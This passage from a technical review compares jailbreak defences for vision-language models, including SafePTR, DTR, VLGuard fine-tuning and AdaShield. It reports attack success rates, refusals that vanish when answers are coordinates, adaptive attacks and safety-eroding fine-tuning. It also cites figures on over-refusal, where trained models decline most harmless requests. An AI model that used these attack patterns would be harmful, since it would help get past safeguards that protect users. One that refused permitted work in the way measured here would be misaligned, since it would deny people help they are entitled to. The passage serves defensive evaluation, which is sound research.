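SAP adds little time. The reported latency is 94.3 milliseconds for the full model, 55.9 with TRIM, and 57.2 with TRIM and SAP. These figures presumably cover only processing the input, since LLaVA takes seconds to generate a long answer. Adding LLaVAGuard, a separate model that screens for unsafe content, gave about the same safety as SAP but took 160.1 milliseconds. Using both SAP and LLaVAGuard reduced ASR on MM-SafetyBench to 41.1%.

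The paper's headline figure, a reduction in ASR of "up to 62%", comes from an extended version of SAP that treats text tokens the same way as visual ones. With FasterVLM, the extended version reduced ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 72.0% to 10.3%, a fall of 62 percentage points, while the visual-only version reduced it to 54.6%. With TRIM, ASR was 20.0% for the extended version and 52.8% for the visual-only one. Changing how the model handles the prompt therefore reduced ASR more than changing how it handles the image, even on attacks that place harmful content in the picture. This makes it more plausible that much of SafePTR's protection also comes from the words it drops. The paper reports only safety scores for the extended version of SAP, so it remains unclear how well a model answers a harmless question when it attends less to the suspicious words in it.

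## Whether the protection carries over to new attacks, outputs and models

Most of the results so far come from tests in which a model gives written answers to a known set of attacks. After release, the model may have to return coordinates instead of sentences, face attackers who have read about its defence, or go through more training. If its protection disappears, its users still get the slower answers or extra refusals.

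Researchers have tested safety fine-tuning, but not token-level defences, on new outputs. The best evidence on how later training affects protection also covers only safety stored in a model's weights. Researchers have tested both approaches against new attacks and on new models, but the tests are too different to compare directly.

### When the answer is a point or a box

Many vision-language models can locate things in a picture, a task known as visual grounding. If asked to find a door handle, a model returns the coordinates of a point on the handle or a rectangle around it. A program that operates a computer can click on such a point, and a robot can reach for the object, so a harmful answer can lead to a harmful action even if no one reads the answer.

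*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Apple and the University of California, Riverside, tested whether refusals carry over to this kind of answer. The team prepared 15,401 harmful requests, each in two forms with the same image and the same aim. The text form asks a question, and the pointing form asks for a location. The requests come from three sources:

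- VLSU supplies 659 requests that pair a harmless image with a harmful aim.
- BBQ-V supplies 14,578 questions that a model can answer only by using a stereotype, such as which group of people in a street uses drugs.
- Asimov-2.0 supplies 164 safety rules for robots, which the team turned into requests for the harm that each rule should prevent. In one, the user wants an object that will roll off a conveyor belt and injure someone.

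Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused in text form, then in pointing form.

| Model | Asimov-2.0 | VLSU | BBQ-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0%, 39.6% | 93.6%, 74.1% | 88.9%, 40.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.4%, 3.7% | 56.8%, 7.7% | 73.4%, 5.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 39.6%, 12.2% | 45.3%, 1.6% | 42.3%, 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.7%, 4.9% | 78.0%, 9.7% | 88.8%, 15.0% |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 20.1%, 3.0% | 41.0%, 3.9% | 86.1%, 0.6% |
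| Average | 43.8%, 12.7% | 62.9%, 19.4% | 75.9%, 16.7% |

Every model refused less often on all three sets when the requests were in pointing form. The average drop was 31 points on Asimov-2.0, 44 on VLSU and 59 on BBQ-V. About 95% of the 15,401 requests are from BBQ-V and only 164 concern physical danger, so the large total is little evidence about physical danger. Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the five models tested, and it also converted many of the source items into requests and judged all the answers. This overlap is not ideal but could hardly explain gaps this large. The scoring may even understate the problem, because it counted an empty answer or a box around something irrelevant as a refusal, even if the model had failed to find the target.

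The researchers think the models learned to refuse in sentences and to locate things in coordinates, but not to combine the two. Results from VisionReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before answering, provide some support. On BBQ-V, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, but its final answer gave a location more than 99% of the time. Wei and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for jailbreaks, in which the model detects the harm but complies anyway.

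Another possibility is that a request for coordinates leaves a model no obvious way to refuse. The team therefore added a system prompt that told four of the models to decline dangerous requests and allowed them to return dummy coordinates when they did. Claude's refusal rate for pointing requests on Asimov-2.0 rose from 39.6% to 73.2%. Qwen3-VL's rose from 9.7% to 39.5% on VLSU but fell from 15.0% to 11.8% on BBQ-V, and VisionReasoner's stayed below 5% on every dataset. The prompt also increased Qwen3-VL's refusals of VLSU's harmless questions in text form from none to 43.7%.

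### Training on refusals in both forms

Fine-tuning worked much better. The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B on only 120 refusals, 100 of them in pointing form. They added 1,400 harmless requests, which the model had answered correctly before training, and 1,548 ordinary pointing examples. They froze the vision encoder and trained the language model for three passes over the data.

The team then repeated the training with parts of the safety data removed. The first three columns of results in the table show the share of harmful pointing requests refused, and PointArena measures ordinary pointing accuracy.

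| Safety data used | VLSU | BBQ-V | Asimov-2.0 | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused | PointArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% | 15.3% | 65.5% |
| Both forms | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% | 24.7% | 65.4% |
| Text form only | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 27.3% | 65.9% |
| Pointing form only | 94.2% | 91.7% | 71.3% | 55.0% | 68.2% |

With both forms, the model refused nearly all the harmful pointing requests in VLSU and BBQ-V, and its pointing accuracy didn't change. It also refused most of those in Asimov-2.0, although none of its training data came from there. It refused 97.2% of the Asimov-2.0 requests to harm people, but only 64.0% of those aimed at property and 59.0% of those aimed at the robot. After training on a similar mixture, VisionReasoner's refusal rate for pointing requests rose from less than 4% to at least 85% on each set.

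After training on text-form safety data, the model refused pointing requests less often than the original model did. The researchers conclude that refusals learned in text do not transfer to pointing, but the comparison has some weaknesses. The text-form version had only 20 refusal examples, compared with 100 in the pointing-only version. The researchers point out that those 20 were enough to raise text refusals on VLSU from 78.0% to 86.5%. However, all 20 came from VLSU, so BBQ-V, where the refusal rate was 0.0%, tested new subject matter as well as a new output. The text-form version also kept the 1,548 ordinary pointing examples, which all rewarded the model for giving a location. These may have taught it to answer any request for coordinates, which would explain why pointing refusals fell instead of staying the same.

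Transfer from pointing to text was much stronger. Training on pointing refusals alone raised text refusals on VLSU to 95.6%, but the model then refused 55.0% of MOSSBench's harmless requests. The text safety data removed for this test included 1,000 answered harmless questions as well as the 20 refusals, and the missing answers probably account for most of the increase in refusals. The model refused less than 5% of harmless pointing requests, for which the training data still included answered examples. A developer therefore seems to need harmless examples in every form of output the model will use.

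Even the full mixture raised refusals of MOSSBench's harmless requests by more than nine percentage points. Refusals of harmful requests built to match them rose from 73.8% to 85.2%. The resulting d′, which measures how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, rose only from 1.66 to 1.73, so in text the model mainly became stricter. For pointing requests on VLSU, d′ rose from about 1.0 to 3.6, so fine-tuning taught the model to make a distinction it had barely made before.

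VLGuard's refusals are all written sentences, so the text-only result suggests that training on them would do little for pointing requests. SafePTR and DTR might not do much better. The SafePTR and DTR papers measure safety only on written answers, and the grounding study compared fine-tuning only with system prompts.

There is one reason to think DTR might work on pointing requests. In the original VisionReasoner, the hidden states of harmful pointing requests lay close to those of harmless text prompts. Fine-tuning moved the harmful requests' hidden states along a refusal direction built in much the same way as DTR's, and DTR is meant to produce a similar movement by reweighting the image. But DTR also deletes about a fifth of the visual tokens, which may cause the model to put its box in the wrong place. A fair test would therefore have to measure pointing accuracy as well as refusals.

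### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in a benchmark are usually older than the defence under test. A low attack success rate (ASR) then shows that the defence stops attacks designed for other models. Once a method is public, an attacker can keep trying variations and use whichever one works. If h(a) is 1 when the defended model gives a harmful answer to input a and 0 when it doesn't, the two situations are

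$$\text{ASR}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(a_i), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{a \in A_i} h(a)$$

where a_i is the benchmark's version of harmful request i, and A_i contains every version that the attacker can try. Since A_i includes a_i, the adaptive rate can never be lower than the fixed one.

An attacker's chance of success can be much higher over repeated attempts than on a single one. Suppose a defence stops 95% of attempts, and an attacker tries ten versions of each request, each with an independent 5% chance of success. At least one version will work for about 40% of requests (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An attacker who learns from each failure would probably succeed more often.

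Jiang and colleagues considered this problem for DTR. An attacker who knows the method would want an image whose tokens receive weights that help the attack. Controlling those weights through the image is hard, so the team approximated such an attack by changing the weights directly. In this experiment, described earlier, zeroing the low-weight tokens led to more refusals, and zeroing the high-weight tokens led to more harmless answers.

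Jiang and colleagues infer that attackers face a dilemma. Attackers need to increase the influence of both the tokens that carry adversarial noise, to avoid a refusal, and the tokens that carry the image's meaning, to get a useful answer. The researchers argue that strengthening one group weakens the other.

This is a plausible reason why DTR might be hard to attack, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers only removed parts of images that others had designed to attack undefended models, which is more likely to break an attack than improve it. They didn't search for a new image that would defeat DTR. DTR's weights also don't have to add up to a fixed total, so in principle both groups could keep high weights. The model's attention does divide a fixed total among tokens, which may create some of the trade-off, but the test doesn't measure how much. The paper leaves attacks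 designed to get around DTR to future work.

SafePTR has even less evidence of this kind. Its developers, Chen and colleagues, tested it mainly on FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K, which are all older than SafePTR. None of the attacks in those main experiments was designed with SafePTR in mind. SafePTR removes the same share of tokens from every input and compares tokens with a published safety instruction, so an attacker would know a good deal about how it works in advance.

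Fine-tuning has faced harder attacks than token-level defences have, and it has often failed to stop them. In the VLGuard study, an attack that kept rewriting its requests still succeeded 20% to 34% of the time against the fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Safety Mirage* also found that simple rewording could get past models trained on VLGuard. The lower ASRs of 1% to 15% that SafePTR and DTR achieved on LLaVA-1.5-7B come from fixed attacks, and VLGuard training also reduced ASR to zero on the fixed attacks in FigStep. A fair comparison would run the same rewriting attack, with the same number of attempts, against all three defences.

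### Moving to another model

Developers can't copy protection from one model to another with either family of defences. With fine-tuning, they can reuse the dataset but have to train each model separately, and the side effects can differ greatly between models. Training on VLGuard did little harm to LLaVA-1.5's ordinary skills, but Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 95% of harmless MOSSBench requests after training on it. The grounding researchers also had to rebuild part of their dataset for each model, because the harmless answers came from the model itself.

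SafePTR needs a new search for vulnerable layers in each model. Chen and colleagues dropped 10% of tokens in all three models they tested, but the defence worked less well on MiniGPT-4-7B than on LLaVA-1.5-7B. A different percentage might have worked better for MiniGPT-4.

DTR needs a new refusal direction for each new model, which takes little work to compute. Jiang and colleagues tested DTR on the two LLaVA models, MiniGPT-v2, InternVL-2.5-26B and Llama 4 Scout, a wider range of designs than in SafePTR's main tests. They have not extended it to models such as GPT-4o, which they describe as processing images and text uniformly. Such models might need a different version of DTR, because it assumes that a separate encoder produces the visual tokens.

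Yin and colleagues tested whether a direction computed from one model works in another. They used the average shift that an image causes in hidden states, which is related to, but not the same as, DTR's refusal direction. They compared LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, the only two of their models with different designs and hidden states of the same size. The two directions were nearly at right angles, and neither worked in the other model. This is only one pair, tested on 20 prompts, but it is a good reason to recompute directions for each model.

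The best depth for the correction was more consistent. In all five models, subtracting the shift raised refusals least at the earliest of three tested layers (by 6 to 29 percentage points) and most at the latest (by 54 to 79). SafePTR, however, works best in fairly early layers, so a developer can't assume that a good layer for one runtime defence will suit another.

### After further training

Companies often train a finished model further, for example to read medical scans or answer customers' questions. This can unintentionally undo safety training. LLaVA's visual training, for instance, removed some of Vicuna's refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar weakening of refusals in text-only language models, although their hidden states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

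Deliberately harmful training can do much more damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) started with Gemma 3 4B, which Google had already trained to be safe. They used LoRA to train it for one round on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist questions and answers. They repeated the training with LoRA's added matrices at ranks from 8 to 256. A higher rank gives the matrices more capacity to change the model.

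The tests used 250 ordinary questions about photographs and 150 varied text prompts, none related to race. The model answered each one three times, and another model rated the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more harmful or biased ones. Gulati and Raval kept only the worst of the three scores, so the averages reflect the model's worst answers rather than its typical ones.

| Model | Questions with images | Text only |
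|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | – |
| Harmful training, rank 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| Harmful training, rank 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |
| Rank 128, then harmless training | 40.8 | – |
| Rank 128, with steering | 50.4 | – |

The harmful behaviour spread well beyond the subject of the training. At rank 8, text-only tests would have shown almost no problem, although the score with images had risen to 39.1. A developer who retrains a vision-language model therefore has to repeat the safety tests with images.

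Gulati and Raval also report severe damage when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. Their score for this, 39.12 ± 1.51, is identical to their score for rank 8, so one of the two may be a copying error.

They tried two repairs. The first was another round of training, on about 2,000 safe examples from BeaverTails-V, which cut the score from 70.7 to 40.8. The second was steering, which leaves the weights alone and changes the hidden states at one layer while the model runs:

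$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha c$$

In this formula, c is the average difference between the damaged model's hidden states and the original's, and α sets the steering strength. With α at 1.7, steering at layer 20 reduced the score to 50.4. The same strength at layer 25 left it at 69.1, probably because the answers became less coherent. Neither repair came close to restoring the original score of 1.4, and steering also requires a copy of the undamaged model.

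These results come from one fairly small model and an extreme kind of training data. They concern the safety that Google built into Gemma, so they don't show how long protection added with VLGuard would last, especially if the later training data were harmless. A developer who controls the later training can mix in the safety examples again. But once the weights are public, other people can retrain the model without those examples.

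Later training can't remove SafePTR or DTR, because neither is stored in the model's weights. Both worked on LLaVA-1.5 even though visual training had already weakened its refusals, so they can tolerate some weakening. But SafePTR's layers and DTR's refusal direction were set after that training, and more training could make them out of date. Updating DTR's direction would be quick, while SafePTR might need another search for layers. If the new training has left the model willing to answer a harmful request even in plain text, reducing the image's influence would not make it refuse.

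## What tests of several defences on the same model show

The best way to choose between fine-tuning and a token-level defence would be to apply each to the same model and run the same tests. The SafePTR and DTR papers compare their methods with other runtime defences, but not with a model fine-tuned on VLGuard or similar data. Three other studies test VLGuard alongside runtime defences, but none includes SafePTR or DTR. Any comparison between the two approaches therefore has to draw on separate studies, whose scores often differ for reasons unrelated to the defences.

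### Why published scores don't line up

The attack success rate (ASR) of FigStep on undefended LLaVA-1.5 differs between studies, partly because they use different judges. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) had two judges score the same answers. GPT-4 rated 84% of them harmful, while a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark rated 50.5% harmful. The team suspects that models often describe the harmful content of a picture without doing what the user asked, and that only GPT-4 counts this as harmful. Under the stricter rule in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, an attack succeeds only if the answer is harmful, fits the request and gives a fair amount of detail.

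| Study | What counts as a successful attack | ASR of LLaVA-1.5 on FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard study | No refusal phrase in the answer | 90.4% |
| Weng and colleagues | GPT-4 finds unsafe content | 84.0% |
| Chen and colleagues (SafePTR) | GPT-4 calls it a jailbreak | 51.0% |
| Weng and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 50.5% |
| *OmniSafeBench-MM* | Harmful, on topic and detailed | 15.5% |

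The requests also differ because two of these studies made FigStep-style images from their own lists of harmful requests. A defence that stops every attack would reduce ASR by 90 points in the first study and by 15 in the last.

The choice of categories can't explain all of the disagreement either. On MM-SafetyBench's images of written text, LLaVA-1.5-7B has an average ASR of 32% in the SafePTR paper, which uses six categories, and 76% in the DTR paper, which adds a seventh. Even if every attack in the seventh category had succeeded, including it would have raised the SafePTR average only to about 42%.

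Usefulness is even harder to compare because the token-level papers report MME and MM-Vet scores, while recent fine-tuning papers report how often models refuse harmless requests on MOSSBench. These results don't show whether SafePTR causes more over-refusal than a good fine-tuning method.

### Runtime defences in the SafePTR and DTR papers

The DTR and SafePTR papers both compare their methods with AdaShield's written safety instruction and CoCA's adjustment of next-word odds. The DTR paper also includes the caption-based ShiftDC, and the SafePTR paper includes ECSO (*Eyes Closed, Safety On*). With ECSO, the model checks its own answer and, if it finds harm, answers again from a caption instead of the picture.

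These are the scores that Chen and colleagues give for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench, ASR | FigStep, ASR | JailBreakV-28K, ASR | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 1,503.6 | 30.3 |
| AdaShield | 12.3% | 13.0% | 14.3% | 1,521.1 | 21.6 |
| ECSO | 33.5% | 29.0% | 46.9% | 1,503.6 | 30.3 |
| CoCA | 44.6% | 28.6% | 51.3% | 1,501.6 | – |
| Immune | 3.5% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1,504.2 | – |
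| SafePTR | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1,538.1 | 32.3 |

AdaShield's measured effect on usefulness depends on the benchmark. It raised LLaVA's MME score slightly but cut its MM-Vet score by 29%. This may be because MME's perception questions need only a yes or no, whereas MM-Vet's open questions give a cautious model more opportunity to refuse or hedge.

AdaShield's average ASR can be misleading too. On DeepSeek-VL2, AdaShield cut ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 65% to 12% for generated pictures but raised it from 57% to 87% for written text. The benchmark average barely changed, from 59.4% without a defence to 57.7% with AdaShield. On MiniGPT-4, AdaShield lowered the MME score from 742 to 475 and slightly increased ASR on JailBreakV-28K.

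For all three models, the usefulness scores with ECSO equal those with no defence on every MME and MM-Vet subtask. ECSO may never have replaced the picture for a harmless question, or the researchers may have assumed that it wouldn't and reused the original scores.

Some of the FigStep scores for CoCA and Immune don't seem to come from the same test as the others. FigStep has 50 requests in each of its ten categories, so each category's ASR should be a multiple of 2%. All the other defences' scores are, but CoCA's include 44.03% and Immune's include 28.21%. Chen and colleagues may have taken these scores, like some of their timings, from an earlier paper. SafePTR's small lead over Immune on FigStep is therefore weak evidence that it works better on this test.

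Jiang and colleagues tested usefulness on the Llama 2 version of LLaVA. The table averages their ten attack tests and MM-Vet's six skills.

| Defence | Average ASR | Average MM-Vet skill score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 39.7 |
| AdaShield | 7.9% | 30.7 |
| CoCA | 20.9% | 22.7 |
| ShiftDC | 17.9% | 36.2 |
| DTR | 6.3% | 38.2 |

DTR was only slightly safer than AdaShield, and AdaShield had the lower ASR on some attacks. DTR's bigger advantage was that it kept far more of the model's usefulness. ShiftDC also kept most of it but did badly against attacks that alter pixels. On the Vicuna version of LLaVA, it reduced ASR on one such attack only from 75.3% to 61.3%, perhaps because its captions miss such changes.

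The two papers report very different results for CoCA. In the SafePTR paper, CoCA barely changes LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on JailBreakV-28K or its MME score. In the DTR paper, it cuts ASR on a subset of JailBreakV-28K from 47–62% to 11–17% and lowers the Llama 2 version's MM-Vet score by over 40%. CoCA's strength is adjustable, so the results might differ because one study used a weak setting and the other a strong one.

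Yin and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared several ways of correcting hidden states. They made all the corrections the same size and compared each with a random change of that size. Subtracting the average image shift beat the random change in 13 of 15 combinations of model and layer.

*Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares all four older defences with its own, which adds a danger signal to suspicious visual tokens instead of removing them. ShiftDC does best of the four in the paper's MM-SafetyBench table, but the numbers are too regular to trust. On both DeepSeek-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, CoCA's attack success rate is 90% of the undefended model's in category after category. The ratio is always about 92% for ECSO, 45% for AdaShield and 30% for ShiftDC. Separate test runs would almost never produce such constant ratios.

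### Fine-tuning alongside runtime defences

Weng and colleagues provide the most useful comparison that includes fine-tuning. They trained four models on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples. Training took less than two hours per model on two A40 GPUs. They also tested AdaShield-A, which uses another language model to improve AdaShield's safety instruction. The ASRs here come from the HarmBench classifier.

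| Model | Test | No defence | VLGuard | AdaShield-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep, ASR | 50.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| | MM-SafetyBench, ASR | 27.0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| | MM-Vet | 30.6 | 30.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-VL | FigStep, ASR | 42.0% | 33.0% | 0% |
| | MM-SafetyBench, ASR | 27.0% | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| | MM-Vet | 49.2 | 50.4 | 49.5 |

Fine-tuning was clearly better for LLaVA-1.5, since the safety instruction halved the model's MM-Vet score. The instruction was clearly better for Qwen-VL, an early model in the Qwen series, because it stopped nearly all the attacks without reducing usefulness, while fine-tuning stopped few. The same instruction method raised LLaVA-1.6's MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 37.2, so its effect can't be predicted even from a closely related model. The study didn't test harmless requests that look dangerous, and VLGuard has since done badly on those.

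VLGuard also reduced LLaVA-1.5's ASR to zero on several attacks with altered pixels, but the researchers had optimised most of those images on other models. In the original VLGuard study, an attacker with access to the fine-tuned model's weights succeeded much more often.

*OmniSafeBench-MM* compares VLGuard with CoCA on LLaVA-1.5. Against HIMRD, an attack that splits a harmful request between the image and the text, VLGuard reduced ASR from 20.2% to 1.2% and CoCA to 0.3%. The comparison covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether CoCA damaged ordinary answers as badly as it did in the DTR paper.

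### Everyday hazards in DailySafe

The newest comparison, *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), tests a different kind of safety, using 195 conversations in which the user never wants anything harmful. In one, the user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later asks about cutting tomatoes on the same board, which now looks empty. The model has to remember the chicken and tell the user to wash the board. Each conversation has three or four user messages and one to three pictures. The subjects range from cooking and medicines to banking.

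Claude Opus 5.5 judged the conversations using a note that described each hazard. The safety rate is the share of conversations in which the model dealt with the hazard and never gave unsafe advice. A bare refusal or a general warning doesn't count. The helpfulness rate is the share in which the model gave real help with the user's task. On a sample of 300 conversations, the judge agreed with human reviewers 89.7% of the time about safety and 88.0% about helpfulness.

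The team applied five safety methods to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Three were fine-tuning on VLGuard, on Think-in-Safety and on Multi-Image Safety (MIS), a dataset of safety examples with several images. The fourth was SafeGRPO, Rong and colleagues' reward-based training. The fifth, EchoSafe, works at runtime and needs no training. It has the model reflect on earlier conversations, stores the resulting safety lessons and retrieves relevant ones to guide later answers. It doesn't remove or reweight tokens.

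The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Instruct: safety | Instruct: helpfulness | Thinking: safety | Thinking: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.9% | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| VLGuard | 1.9% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Think-in-Safety | 7.9% | 6.2% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| MIS | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| SafeGRPO | 4.3% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| EchoSafe | 7.9% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 10.4% |

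None of the methods made either model reliable. EchoSafe's best safety rate was about 25 out of 195 conversations. SafeGRPO's effects were only two or three conversations in either direction, so they could easily be due to chance.

VLGuard reduced helpfulness the most. Over three runs, each VLGuard-trained model gave useful help in 2 of 585 conversations. Deng and colleagues don't mention adding the ordinary examples that VLGuard's recipe includes, and they don't report how many of the failures were refusals. Heavy over-refusal would fit how similarly trained models did on MOSSBench.

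EchoSafe had an advantage over the fine-tuned models because it built its memory during the test. It kept a separate memory for each subject area, so it could learn from earlier conversations about similar tasks. This memory might help less when a user asks about something new.

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of safety method. Claude Opus 5.5 had a safety rate of 92.7% (with itself as the judge), and GPT-6 Sol had 92.5%. These rates don't just reflect general caution, because both models supported the user's plan much more often when there was no hazard. In 60 pairs of conversations, the researchers edited one earlier message so that the hazard was either present or absent. Claude Opus 5.5 supported the plan 3.3% of the time with the hazard and 73.3% without it, while GPT-6 Sol supported it 17.2% and 85.0% of the time.

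SafePTR and DTR might not help much with this problem. Both try to restore refusals of harmful requests, but these conversations contain no harmful request, and a bare refusal would fail the test. The images also don't seem to be the main obstacle for the two Qwen models, since both still had safety rates below 10% when human-written descriptions replaced the images.

### How much the older models can tell us

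The evidence for SafePTR and DTR comes largely from LLaVA and MiniGPT models released in 2023, which are unusually easy to jailbreak with simple attacks. Jiang and colleagues also tested DTR on InternVL-2.5-26B, a newer and larger model. On the hardest HADES attack, DTR reduced InternVL's ASR from 23.1% to 3.5%. LLaVA-1.5's ASR without a defence was far higher than InternVL's. Undefended InternVL resisted JailBreakV-28K so well that the team left out those results.

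Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, report attack success rates of 25–40% for undefended Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision on JailBreakV-28K and MM-SafetyBench. Qwen3-VL-8B already refuses nearly all blatantly harmful requests. A defence has fewer harmful answers to prevent in such models, but it still slows every harmless query or adds a risk of error.

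Newer models aren't safer against every attack, though. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, an attack called MML disguises the harmful request with a kind of encryption and relies on the model to decode it. The attack succeeded 0.7% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, 50.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% on Gemma 3 27B. LLaVA-1.5 probably can't follow the instructions well enough to produce a harmful answer.

Defences that work on simple attacks may also do badly on MML. On GPT-4o, AdaShield reduced ASR on FigStep from 9.7% to 1.3%, but on MML only from 56.6% to 37.9%. ECSO reduced ASR less than AdaShield on FigStep, to 8.3%, but more on MML, to 27.5%. The published tests of SafePTR and DTR don't include MML, and LLaVA-1.5 would not be a useful model for testing them on it because its ASR on MML is already close to zero.
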